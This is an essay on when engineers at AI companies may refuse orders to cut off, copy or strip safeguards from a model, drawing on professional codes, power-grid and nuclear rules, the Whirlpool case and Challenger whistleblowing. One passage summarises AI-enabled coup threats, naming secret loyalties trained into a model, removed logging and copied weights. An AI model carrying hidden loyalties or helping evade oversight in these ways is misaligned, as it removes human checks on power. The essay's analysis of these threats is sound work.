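In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defines conscientious refusal as not complying with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order. Unlike someone engaged in civil disobedience, the refuser need not be trying to persuade the majority, and her reasons may be religious or personal. Rawls assumes that the authorities know about the refusal, and he calls hidden refusal "conscientious evasion". He also thinks people in a reasonably just society should generally comply with unjust laws, provided the injustice stays within certain limits. On this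 view, an engineer needs more than a belief that the order is unjust to justify refusing it. If she does refuse, others may still carry it out.

### What the professional codes require

An AI engineer might consult the codes of three professional bodies. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, both tell engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration".

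The NSPE code of ethics also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers and to keep business information confidential. When an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify the employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code does not identify that authority, and notifying it is different from refusing the order. If an employer insists on plans that break engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project, which is the closest the code comes to requiring refusal. This rule gives little help where no accepted standard exists for cutting off a frontier model.

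IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", to avoid unlawful conduct, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The IEEE code has no clause on refusing an order. If a lawful order seems dangerous, a member can disclose the danger, but the code does not settle whether she should carry out the order in the meantime.

The ACM Code of Ethics deals with disobedience most directly. Members must follow laws and their employers' policies "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it. A clause about competence adds that a professional's ethical judgement "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. An engineer could reasonably cite this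 clause when declining a task.

Another ACM clause permits access to computer systems without authorisation when "compelled by the public good". In a fictional case study, the ACM booklet defends security teams that release a worm to destroy malicious services at a web host, after the host ignored repeated requests to act. An engineer who wants to obstruct an order could read too much into that, since the worm attacks criminal services and the same code requires members to be honest. ACM also asks leaders to take care when they retire systems that people depend on, which counts against an abrupt cut-off.

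None of the three codes settles what to do when stopping a system and leaving it running could both hurt people. An engineer who shuts down a model and one who refuses to may each sincerely claim to be putting public safety first.

### "Someone else will do it"

An engineer's manager may tell her that the order will go ahead whether or not she helps. Even if this is true, it affects what her refusal would achieve more than it affects her responsibility. *An ethical defense of safer supply* cites an example in which Red sells Pat a gun that Pat uses for a murder. Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere, because Red supplied the gun. Lawson (2013) goes further in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, arguing that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are blameworthy even if their own part makes no causal difference.

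Lepora and Goodin give some weight to how replaceable a contributor is. They call a contribution essential if the wrong could not happen without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if it matters in only some of the ways the wrong might happen. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, because the first assassin might miss. If forty engineers could run a script, the one who runs it makes a less central contribution than if only two could, and on this account bears somewhat less blame.

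An engineer's claim that someone else would carry out the order anyway excuses her most when the order is merely questionable and her replacement would be less careful. If she knows which hospitals to warn and her replacement doesn't, refusing may only make things worse. The claim excuses very little when the act is plainly wrong, because every member of a large team could say the same. It may also be false, since nobody else may be available at half past six on a Friday, and colleagues who refuse together are much harder to replace.

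A replaceable engineer can also refuse with less risk to others. If thirty-nine colleagues can still carry out a necessary shutdown, she can step aside without endangering anyone. An engineer who alone holds the credentials can block the order by refusing. She can do more to prevent a wrong, but also more damage if she has misjudged the order, so she needs better grounds for refusing one that might be protective.

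### Insiders as a check on power

People who want to seize power illegally have usually needed many others to help. In August 1991, officers of a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader with AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would no longer need people who might refuse. They worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden in a model during training, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

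While humans still train and run AI systems, a plan to take secret control of one may need engineers to set the model's loyalties, remove the logging or copy the weights. If so, engineers should be most suspicious of orders that would make their future consent unnecessary, such as an instruction to give one executive sole control of a model and hide the change from everyone else.

Engineers who are ready to refuse orders could also block a legitimate emergency shutdown. Suppose five engineers must carry out an order, nobody can replace them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The order then goes through about 59 per cent of the time, whether it comes from a plotter or from officials trying to stop a dangerous system. If each engineer instead refuses bad orders half the time and good ones 2 per cent of the time, a bad order goes through about 3 per cent of the time and a good one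 about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently, whereas real colleagues influence one another. But the example shows why a general readiness to refuse is a poor safeguard unless engineers can tell good orders from bad ones.

Some features of an order can help an engineer decide whether to comply. A shutdown usually reduces what anyone can do with a system, while a handover or the removal of safeguards gives somebody more power. An order kept secret from the company's own lawyers and board is a bad sign. These signs are not conclusive, since a government could also order a shutdown to silence its critics.

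### Three versions of the order

The engineer can compare the harm from the two mistakes she might make. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrong, *C* the harm if she complies with a wrong order, and *R* the harm if she refuses a right one. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *C*). This threshold is 10 per cent if wrongly complying would be nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing, and 90 per cent if the reverse is true. Renzo would want *R* to include the damage to an authority when people can no longer rely on it.

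Suppose first that the order is lawful but unwise. The letter is genuine, the lawyers have confirmed it, and the engineer thinks officials have overreacted to a narrow weakness in the safeguards. If she complies, customers lose the service for a while. If she refuses and is wrong about the risk, attackers may keep using the model, and she can't see the intelligence that would show whether she is right. She should explain what will break, suggest a narrower cut-off, and then comply under protest. If she knows that a particular hospital needs the model tonight to keep patients alive, she should also ask for that account to stay on, and may be right to refuse to cut it off. If she complies and people suffer, ACM expects those responsible for unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can.

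Now suppose the order may not be legal but is reversible. The lawyer says that the department has cited export rules, that nobody is sure they cover remote access, and that the company will comply while it considers a challenge. The engineer can't resolve that question by seven, but a court may be able to resolve it later. She should normally comply, record her objection, and save the settings so she can restore access quickly. She should also ask when the company will review the decision, because a cut-off that is tolerable for a weekend could ruin a small customer in a month. She could also reasonably decline if a colleague is ready to take over, but if she is the only person with credentials, refusing would effectively decide the legal question for everyone.

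In the last version, the order is plainly unlawful and its effects are irreversible. Her manager tells her to copy the model's weights to a private server for an official's personal use, with the safeguards removed, and to keep the copy out of the logs. There is no letter, and he tells her not to call the lawyers. She should refuse, because she would be acting knowingly, at the last step before the harm, and nobody could reliably get the weights back. If she has somehow misunderstood a legitimate request, the company can check it and send the weights on Monday. Few real disputes are this clear, and neither the June controls nor the Pentagon's demand was.

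### How to refuse openly

The engineer should tell her manager promptly that she will not carry out the order, and give the reason in a sentence or two. It helps to say whether her objection is legal, moral or about safety, and what would change her mind. For example, "I won't do this until a lawyer confirms the order" tells the manager what to do next. She should not invent a technical fault or pretend to be busy. Openness may not protect her job, since the law protects refusal only in some circumstances.

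After refusing, the engineer needs to leave the system in a safe and known state. If she has already begun the work, she should finish or reverse any step that would be dangerous to leave half done, and explain exactly what she has and hasn't done. She should keep watching for unrelated faults until someone relieves her. Changing passwords or locking out colleagues would turn an open refusal into obstruction.

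Medicine offers a model for handing over work that someone refuses to do. *Conscience at the End of Life* describes the usual compromise, in which a doctor who refuses to provide a service must promptly transfer the patient to a willing colleague. This spares patients delay, but it also treats the refusal as a private matter, regardless of whether the doctor might be right. Some doctors think that a referral still makes them complicit. In a systematic review, *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, 32 of 58 articles discussed complicity, including through mandatory referrals.

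An engineer who refuses a disputed but apparently lawful order can hand over the shift and the technical information without recruiting her own replacement. If the order is plainly unlawful, she should take it to the company's lawyers and security team, or to someone senior who is not involved, rather than pass the task to a willing colleague.

Finally, she should write down what happened while she still remembers it, in the incident log or another approved company system. The entry should say when it happened, who gave the order, what words they used, why she refused and what state the system was in. It could be as short as this: "18:40. My manager asked me to copy the model's weights to an outside server. I asked for the written order and the name of the approving officer, and received neither. I declined. I have copied nothing and changed no settings. I called the legal team at 18:43."

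## How power grids, nuclear plants and workplaces handle refused orders

The engineer's log entry resembles the records kept on power grids, where a company that does not follow an instruction must be able to document why. Power companies, nuclear plants and factories already have written rules on refusal. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, urged AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He was mainly concerned with how the companies prevent failures, but hazardous industries have also had to decide what happens when someone refuses an order.

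### Instructions on the power grid

Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, and a delay in one control room can black out people hundreds of miles away. They therefore give each other binding orders, called operating instructions. A reliability coordinator watches a wide area and has the highest authority. Transmission operators run the high-voltage lines, and balancing authorities match generation to demand. All three can instruct power stations and the local companies that deliver electricity to customers, including data centres.

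The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that make these instructions binding. *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires a company to comply with an instruction unless it "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate "safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4, 2017) makes the same exceptions for instructions from a reliability coordinator.

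Suppose a transmission operator tells a local power company to disconnect a data centre. The company could decline if the switch has jammed, or if a repair crew is working on the line and switching it would break the safety rules. It could not decline just because its staff think the instruction is unnecessary or have heard that the data centre runs an important AI model.

A company that can't comply must inform whoever gave the instruction. TOP-001-6 sets no time limit, but IRO-001-4's table of violations lists failure to report the problem "upon recognition". Both standards grade failure to report as "severe", the same as an unjustified refusal. If a switch has jammed, the report lets the coordinator try another one. Without it, the coordinator may wrongly believe that the data centre is off and overload a line as a result.

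The company must also keep a copy of the requirement it relied on, so an auditor can check whether the exception applied. Operators' logs and voice recordings are evidence of what people said at the time. An operator who feels uneasy about an instruction but can't point to any requirement has no ground for refusing it under these standards.

Companies must follow NERC's instructions in ordinary conditions as well as in emergencies. NERC says it made this change after federal regulators proposed that directives should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies". An operator therefore doesn't need to decide whether an emergency exists before complying, which avoids an argument when time may be very short.

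These duties fall on companies, so the exceptions do not directly protect an individual who refuses. If an operator declines an instruction for a reason not on the list, her employer has violated the standard, and nothing in the standard prevents the employer from disciplining her.

NERC does require companies to give their control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment, so a maintenance team should not switch it off without their agreement. An AI company could give its on-call engineers similar authority over planned work that disables logging or monitoring. An engineer who received a suspicious request to turn off the logs could then withhold approval without having to prove that anyone meant harm.

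### Emergency orders to utilities and data centres

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the Secretary of Energy give orders to the electricity industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the system operates during an emergency. The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short-term crisis such as a hurricane or extreme heat, and 61 in the last two years.

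Some of the recent orders apply to data centres. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records that in January 2026 the Texas grid operator gained authority to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators. In May the department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) gave the same authority to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C. The weather was unusually hot, and PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at the peak on May 18.

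PJM could use the generators only as a last resort, when it was about to cut off customers or was already doing so. The order exempted sites with critical needs, such as hospitals, emergency call centres and water treatment plants, and allowed time for an orderly ramp-down afterwards. PJM had to report to the department within a day which generators it had told to run, and the order expired at 11:59 p.m. on May 20. A data-centre engineer who read it would have found the legal power, the type of site, the exemptions and the end date, which are most of what she would need to check.

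She would also have seen that it did not require her to stop any AI model. A data centre that switches to its own generators can keep running as long as the generators do. The Congressional Research Service adds that it is unclear how much grid operators have used this backup power.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, goes further. It provides for cutting off large new customers, generally those drawing at least 75 megawatts, when a power shortage forces grid operators to disconnect someone. Many new AI data centres are that large. Cutting off a data centre might actually stop the model running there, unless the site had enough backup power, but for reasons unrelated to what the model was doing.

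Officials who wanted to cut a data centre's power because its model was dangerous would have trouble relying on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Energy Secretary may use it only when a threat to the grid's reliability needs urgent action from the Energy Department itself. A model that was attacking the grid might meet that test. If the model was only misbehaving on other people's computers, a utility operator who received such an order would have good reason to seek legal advice.

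That ruling concerned J.H. Campbell, an old coal-fired power station in Michigan. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) recounts that the owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning to close the plant and replace its output. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plans. On May 23, 2025, a week before the planned closure, the department ordered the company to keep the plant available.

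Consumers Energy complied with the order, and keeping the plant running has cost $259 million, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. The company wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states. Three states and several public interest groups sued to challenge the order, and the company intervened on the government's side. A company that expects its customers to pay for obeying an order has less reason to fight it, so it helps if outsiders can sue.

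The court set the order aside nearly sixteen months after the department issued it. On November 13, two months after the ruling, the department issued a new order for the same plant, effective until February 12, 2027 (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). An engineer who complies because a court can review the order later will probably wait a long time for a ruling, and the government may then issue another order.

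Tri-State and Platte River, two owners of Craig Unit 1, a coal-fired unit in Colorado, complied under protest with a similar order. In a Tri-State announcement, the head of Platte River said his company would "continue to comply with federal law" but disagreed that the plant needed to stay open. The two owners requested a rehearing, arguing that the department had failed to identify a valid emergency and was taking their property without just compensation. The department has kept renewing the order, most recently until December 25, 2026.

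The law makes compliance the safer choice for a utility. According to the National Law Review, Section 202(c) protects a company from liability for what it does to comply while an order is in force, even if a court later sets the order aside. The company can therefore obey without first predicting the outcome of a lawsuit. The section doesn't protect a company that refuses.

### Nuclear workers who refuse an unlawful practice

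Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Employee protection*, covers nuclear plants, their contractors and the agencies that oversee them. It bars employers from dismissing or otherwise penalising an employee for refusing to take part in a practice that the nuclear laws make unlawful, if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer. Congress added this protection for refusal in 1992.

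The worker must therefore give a reason. If she says "I won't sign this inspection record, because nobody inspected the valve," her manager can send someone to inspect it, or show her that a colleague already has. If she leaves the record unsigned and goes home without saying why, he can do neither, and she can't rely on the clause that protects refusal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule in the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations, also covers practices that the commission's requirements forbid. This matters because a statute is unlikely to mention the valve, but a technical regulation might.

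A worker who thinks her employer has punished her for refusing an order has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. She must show that her refusal was a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing if she had not refused. This is a fairly demanding test for employers, who can usually find fault with the work of someone they want to dismiss.

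If she wins, the Labor Department must order the employer to reinstate her with back pay, and it can add compensation. She can also recover her legal costs. The department is supposed to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. Congress evidently expected some cases to take much longer, because the U.S. Code lets her go to federal court if a year passes without a final decision.

The wording is less clear about whether it protects a worker who refuses in good faith but is wrong about the law. It protects refusal of a practice "made unlawful" by the nuclear statutes, which could mean that the practice must actually be illegal. But it requires her to identify only an "alleged" illegality, which suggests some room for error. A company writing its own rule could settle this in a sentence.

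Section 211 also covers refusals only when the practice is unlawful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a wider policy, issued in 1996, that plant operators should maintain a "safety-conscious work environment" in which staff can raise concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. The policy covers an engineer who thinks a lawful procedure is dangerous. It encourages her to speak up but gives her no right to refuse, and it is not directly enforceable because it is a policy statement.

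Employers must display the text of section 211 at work. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, publishes a notice for nuclear workers that lists refusal as a protected act. Workers can therefore learn the rule before they get into a dispute with a manager.

### Refusing dangerous work

American workers in other industries have a narrower right to refuse, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). The case concerned a household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, where maintenance workers had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about twenty feet above the floor. Several workers had fallen partly through the screen, and on June 28, 1974, one man fell all the way through and died.

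Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and pointed out dangerous sections of the screen. They were dissatisfied with the response and asked the plant's safety director how to contact federal inspectors. He told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing", but gave them the contact details, and Deemer called the agency that day.

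The next night their foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's order, issued after the death, that nobody should step on the screen. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Labor Department sued on their behalf, relying on its rule about imminent danger. The rule bars an employer from punishing an employee who refuses in good faith to expose himself to a danger that a reasonable person in his position would conclude could kill or seriously injure him. It applies only if there is too little time for an inspection or other normal enforcement, and if the employee has, where possible, asked the employer to correct the danger. Workers have no general right under the rule to walk off a job because it may be unsafe.

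In February 1980, more than five years after the refusal, the Court unanimously upheld the rule. It found that the reprimands were clearly discrimination, but left a lower court to decide about the six hours' pay. Regular enforcement was hardly faster. Inspectors had proposed a $600 penalty for the unsafe screen, and a review commission took nearly five years to uphold the citation, then gave the company six more months to fix the problem.

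The rule can protect a worker who honestly misjudges the danger, if a reasonable person would have reached the same conclusion at the time. He still takes a risk by refusing, because he can lose that protection if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

A worker can also remove only himself from the danger. The Supreme Court noted that the rule gives workers no power to make the employer fix a hazard or to clear other people from the area. Congress was wary of giving such power even to officials. When it passed the workplace safety law in 1970, it rejected proposals to let the Labor Department shut all or part of a plant without a court order, for up to five days in the House version and 72 hours in the Senate's. Opponents didn't want officials to be able to do such damage to a business without judicial safeguards.

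The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could suspend an AI model for up to 45 days with very little court review. The bill's supporters could reasonably answer that a dangerous model might harm far more people than one factory could. Still, this power would be much broader than the one Congress refused to give workplace inspectors.

Many companies in construction, oil and other dangerous industries go beyond the legal rule by giving staff stop-work authority, which lets them halt a task they believe is dangerous until someone has reviewed it. A worker with this authority on a building site can stop a crane lift for the whole crew, while Deemer and Cornwell could only decline to do their own part. Because the authority usually comes from company policy, it does little good if managers resent people who use it.

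The Whirlpool case suggests why workers may hesitate to refuse even when they have good grounds. Deemer and Cornwell knew that a colleague had died twelve days earlier, and the company's safety director still warned them to think about what they were doing. Someone facing a less obvious hazard, with a crew waiting and a manager worried about delays, might well carry on.

### What an AI company could borrow

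These rules have some features in common. They limit the grounds for refusal, and they expect the person or company refusing to tell whoever gave the order. They differ more in how they treat mistakes:

| | Grid instructions | Nuclear law | Imminent-danger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusing | Physically impossible, or breaks a safety, equipment or legal requirement | The practice is unlawful under nuclear law | Real danger of death or serious injury to the worker, and no time for normal enforcement |
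| Notice | Tell whoever issued the instruction | Identify the illegality to the employer | Ask the employer to correct the danger, where possible |
| Who checks afterwards | NERC or a regional body | Labor Department, then the courts | The courts, if the Labor Department sues |
| Honest mistake | The company may have violated the standard | Unclear from the text | Protected if reasonable |

The grid's rule suits orders to restrict or shut down an AI system. An engineer would comply unless the command could not work or would break a law or a written safety requirement, and would say at once if she could not comply. But she may have no written requirement to cite. Grid operators can look up the maximum load on a transformer, while AI engineers have no similar limit on how many hospitals an order may cut off.

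A company could write some of these requirements in advance. It could keep a list of customers it will not disconnect without warning, and require two named officers to approve any copy of a model's weights. The engineer could then cite a rule her managers had already accepted, which would be easier than persuading them of a new principle after receiving an order.

Written rules will not settle every dispute about danger. Workers at the Whirlpool plant could see the screen and knew that a man had fallen through it. But in June 2026 officials and Anthropic's chief executive disagreed about how serious the same jailbreak was. If the company had protected every refusal based on a reasonable belief about danger, one engineer could have refused to switch the model off because hospitals needed it, and another could have refused to switch it back on because attackers might exploit it.

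The company would therefore have to decide what happens to the model separately from whether to punish the engineer. It can assign the task to someone else and still accept that she refused in good faith. Section 211 similarly bars the nuclear regulator from waiting for a worker's retaliation case to finish before acting on a substantial safety hazard. It also bars the regulator from treating a finding that nobody retaliated as evidence that the plant is safe.

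Refusal is also safer in some jobs than in others. If Deemer and Cornwell had been wrong about the screen, their refusal would have left some fallen parts on it overnight. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to remove a model's safeguards leaves them in place, but one who refuses to shut down a dangerous model leaves it running. Stop-work authority has the same weakness, because using it to halt a shutdown lets the hazard continue.

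A company could reasonably let engineers decline to remove safeguards or hand over weights whenever they have a reasonable concern and state it openly. It should let them decline to restrict or stop a system only on one of the listed grounds. It could also give research engineers stop-work authority over a new training run or release, where a pause usually costs money and delays work but leaves the public no worse off.

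The imminent-danger rule would rarely protect an AI engineer, because it covers danger to the worker. An engineer who switches off a filter is in no danger herself, even though she may endanger thousands of other people. Nuclear law fits better because it lets workers refuse an unlawful practice that doesn't put them at risk. But it depends on decades of detailed regulation, and few decisions about an AI model have legal rules that specific.

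Review would have to be much faster than it was in the Campbell and Whirlpool cases. On the grid, the person who hears about a refusal is already on duty and can try something else within minutes. An AI company could approach that speed by keeping a lawyer and a senior safety engineer on call, with authority to confirm, narrow or suspend an order within half an hour. Neither should report to the person who gave the order. This would be hard to arrange when the order comes from the chief executive, so the company would probably need a board member or an outside reviewer for those cases.

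Finally, the company should not fire an engineer for an honest mistake, whether she carried out an order that a court later struck down or openly refused one on an accepted ground and turned out to be wrong. If the company protected only compliance, as section 202(c) does, its staff would have a reason to obey even an order to strip a model's safeguards. The protection should not cover someone who secretly breaks the rules. Section 211 similarly excludes an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from her employer.

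Rules like these might have made the on-call engineer's Friday less difficult. At 6:10 she would have told her manager that she needed a confirmed order, and called the duty lawyer. By 6:40 the lawyer would have read the letter, and the safety engineer would have checked the list of hospitals. If the order allowed no exceptions, someone would have had twenty minutes to warn the hospitals before she cut off their access.

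## Deciding whether to report, protest publicly or resign

By Saturday morning the on-call engineer has either carried out the order or refused it. If she still thinks the company or the government is doing something dangerous, she has to decide whether to report it to someone who could act on it, whether to protest publicly, and whether to resign.

People who write about whistleblowing usually assume that it needs a justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think employees owe their firms some loyalty, which a good enough reason can outweigh. Others reply that an employee only exchanges labour for money and owes no loyalty.

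### What De George and Davis ask of an engineer

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, wrote five rules of thumb for engineers who know that their company's product is dangerous. Lee quotes them in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. An engineer may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her superiors and received no satisfactory response, and she has then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

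De George sets strict conditions for a duty to report partly because whistleblowers often suffer for speaking. Tyler Shultz told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about how well its products worked. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars as a result. De George thinks nobody has a duty to make such a sacrifice for a warning that probably won't work.

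The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the duty to blow the whistle comes from the employee's own part in the wrongdoing. On his complicity theory, she must reveal what she knows if she believes, correctly and with justification, that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks publicly. She doesn't have to show that speaking will prevent anything. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his remark that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

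The two theories can imply different duties for an AI engineer. Suppose she wrote a filter that her company tells customers is reliable, but she knows it misses a third of dangerous requests. Davis would say she must speak out if the deception is serious, because her work makes the false claim believable. De George would also ask how badly the failures could hurt anyone and whether speaking out would help.

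*On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists Davis's three objections to the older theory as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. People normally have a duty to prevent harm to others only when it requires a modest sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their careers. Some whistleblowers reveal wrongs, such as a falsified record, that don't harm anyone in the ordinary sense. They also rarely prevent the harm they warn about, so a duty that depends on success would hardly ever apply.

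### The night before the Challenger launch

Both sides of this argument have used the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between each booster's sections would not seal properly in the cold. In a 1985 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he warned that unless the company put a team on the problem, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

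On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 18°F overnight. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly describes how he and other engineers at Thiokol advised NASA that evening not to launch the shuttle Challenger below 53°F. A NASA manager, Larry Mulloy, called their data inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers muted the line to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, showed them sketches and photographs again, but gave up when nobody would answer. The general manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

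Boisjoly met some of De George's conditions that night, since the danger was grave and he had told his superiors. But the main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and NASA planned to launch at 9:38 the next morning, so he had no realistic way to reach the board. His evidence was also incomplete. NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns, and he could not, because he still lacked the additional data he had been trying to get since October.

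De George presents his first three conditions as sufficient to permit going public, but not as necessary. Boisjoly would not necessarily have been wrong to telephone a newspaper without meeting all three, but the conditions would not clearly have permitted it, even with the harm only hours away. Sensibly read, they require an engineer to exhaust only the channels she has time to use.

The Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* asks students what else Boisjoly could have done. It considers warning the astronauts, rallying colleagues and writing to more senior managers, and rejects the last for lack of time. In the same account, Boisjoly says he missed a chance to speak before the teleconference ended. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, asked whether anyone had anything else to say, but Boisjoly was so upset that he doesn't remember the question.

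The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. They also knew little about the history of the joints or another contractor's concern about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all of this. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns to the next level of management.

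This weakens Davis's objection about failure. Boisjoly failed to prevent the disaster at least partly because his warning went no further than managers who had already made up their minds. If warnings often fail for that reason, the remedy is a way to report concerns past those managers, and a theory based on preventing harm can require one.

Davis's theory fits Boisjoly's conduct after the disaster better. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers told witnesses to answer the commission's questions with only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He, Thompson and their colleague Allan McDonald ignored the advice, and Boisjoly handed a commissioner a packet of his memos. This could not save the crew, though it could help prevent another accident. Complicity explains more directly why he felt he had to do it. He had come to think that managers at NASA and Thiokol were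 "using me to supply them with the fine joint details", which made them sound knowledgeable while they told only part of the story. If he had kept quiet, his expertise would have helped them mislead the commission.

As a result, Thiokol kept Boisjoly away from NASA while telling him how important he was to the redesign, and an executive rebuked him for making the company's problems public. After the commission published testimony about the reassignments and senators complained, the company restored his position, but he says the change was superficial. He stopped working in July 1986 and later lived on disability payments of 60 per cent of his salary. He also says that some people who had stayed silent were promoted.

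Kline defends the older theory and argues that Davis misread both it and the Challenger case. He adds that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when a disclosure leads to job losses at the company. Presumably they want to prevent harm rather than keep employees' consciences clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Davis's theory covers only people who still work for the firm. It therefore leaves out Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed a tobacco company, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the National Security Agency.

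That gap matters to an engineer who has refused an order. If she declined to copy a model's weights and a colleague then copied them, her work no longer contributes to the wrong, so under Davis's account she has no duty to warn anyone. She may still be the only person willing to say what happened, and De George's reasons for speaking apply to her as much as before. Davis is more useful to an engineer who complied, because he explains why she can owe the public the truth even if it is too late to stop the harm.

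### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture a lone employee who breaks with her firm. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) agree that such dissent may deserve praise, but they don't think it is a duty. They argue that the duty to report wrongdoing comes with the job, because people who hold a position in an organisation share responsibility for keeping it accountable, and reporting is one way to do that.

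Bocchiola and Ceva's *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* describes reporting as an ordinary practice through which officeholders examine and correct their own institution. On this account, an AI engineer who discovered that her company had misreported a safety test should report it as routinely as she would a failing server. If that had been the practice at NASA, Reinartz would have had to pass on Thiokol's concerns as part of his job, and the Challenger astronauts' lives would not have depended on an engineer's willingness to wreck his career.

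The theory also seems to place demands on the company, because staff cannot treat reporting as routine if they have nowhere to send a report or if managers punish them for reporting. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest using this view alongside the older one, which treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience. An engineer could reasonably start with the routine duty and consider public disclosure if that fails.

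*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* objects to a related theory by the philosophers Ceva and Ferretti. It argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that the theory doesn't distinguish well enough between people with different amounts of power. The second objection applies strongly to AI companies, where a head of safety who can delay a release is more responsible for a bad one than a new researcher who ran one of forty tests.

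*Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review of Ceva and Bocchiola's book, calls for more attention to loyalty and to the special case of national security. An engineer who has received a secret government order may have a duty of office to report a problem and a legal duty not to describe it to most of the people who could help. She needs to find someone allowed to hear it before she decides how much to say.

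### When the concern is a risk and no law forbids it

Boisjoly said that night that the launch was too risky, but he did not accuse anyone of a crime. Many AI staff raise the same kind of concern about a model. They have to persuade people that an event which hasn't happened is likely enough to worry about, whereas someone who reports a bribe can point to the payment and the statute.

Success so far can make that very difficult. By January 1986, ten shuttle missions had flown safely since Boisjoly began working on the joint. If each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, ten flights in a row would still be safe about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Ten safe releases of an AI model are similarly weak evidence against a moderate risk, and weaker still if the next model is more capable.

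Because an engineer can't prove that a disaster will happen, she can try to meet De George's evidence condition by convincing an impartial observer that the risk is higher than the company admits, or higher than the people exposed to it would accept. Her case is stronger if she says how likely she thinks the harm is, which tests or incidents she bases this on, and what result would change her mind.

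She should also consider who has the burden of proof. Boisjoly says NASA had always made contractors show that it was safe to fly, but that evening it made Thiokol's engineers show that it was unsafe. They had too little data to show either. An AI company that has promised to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it has accepted the burden that NASA usually placed on contractors. If the company skips the demonstration, an engineer can report that without having to predict a catastrophe, and others can check her claim in the company's records.

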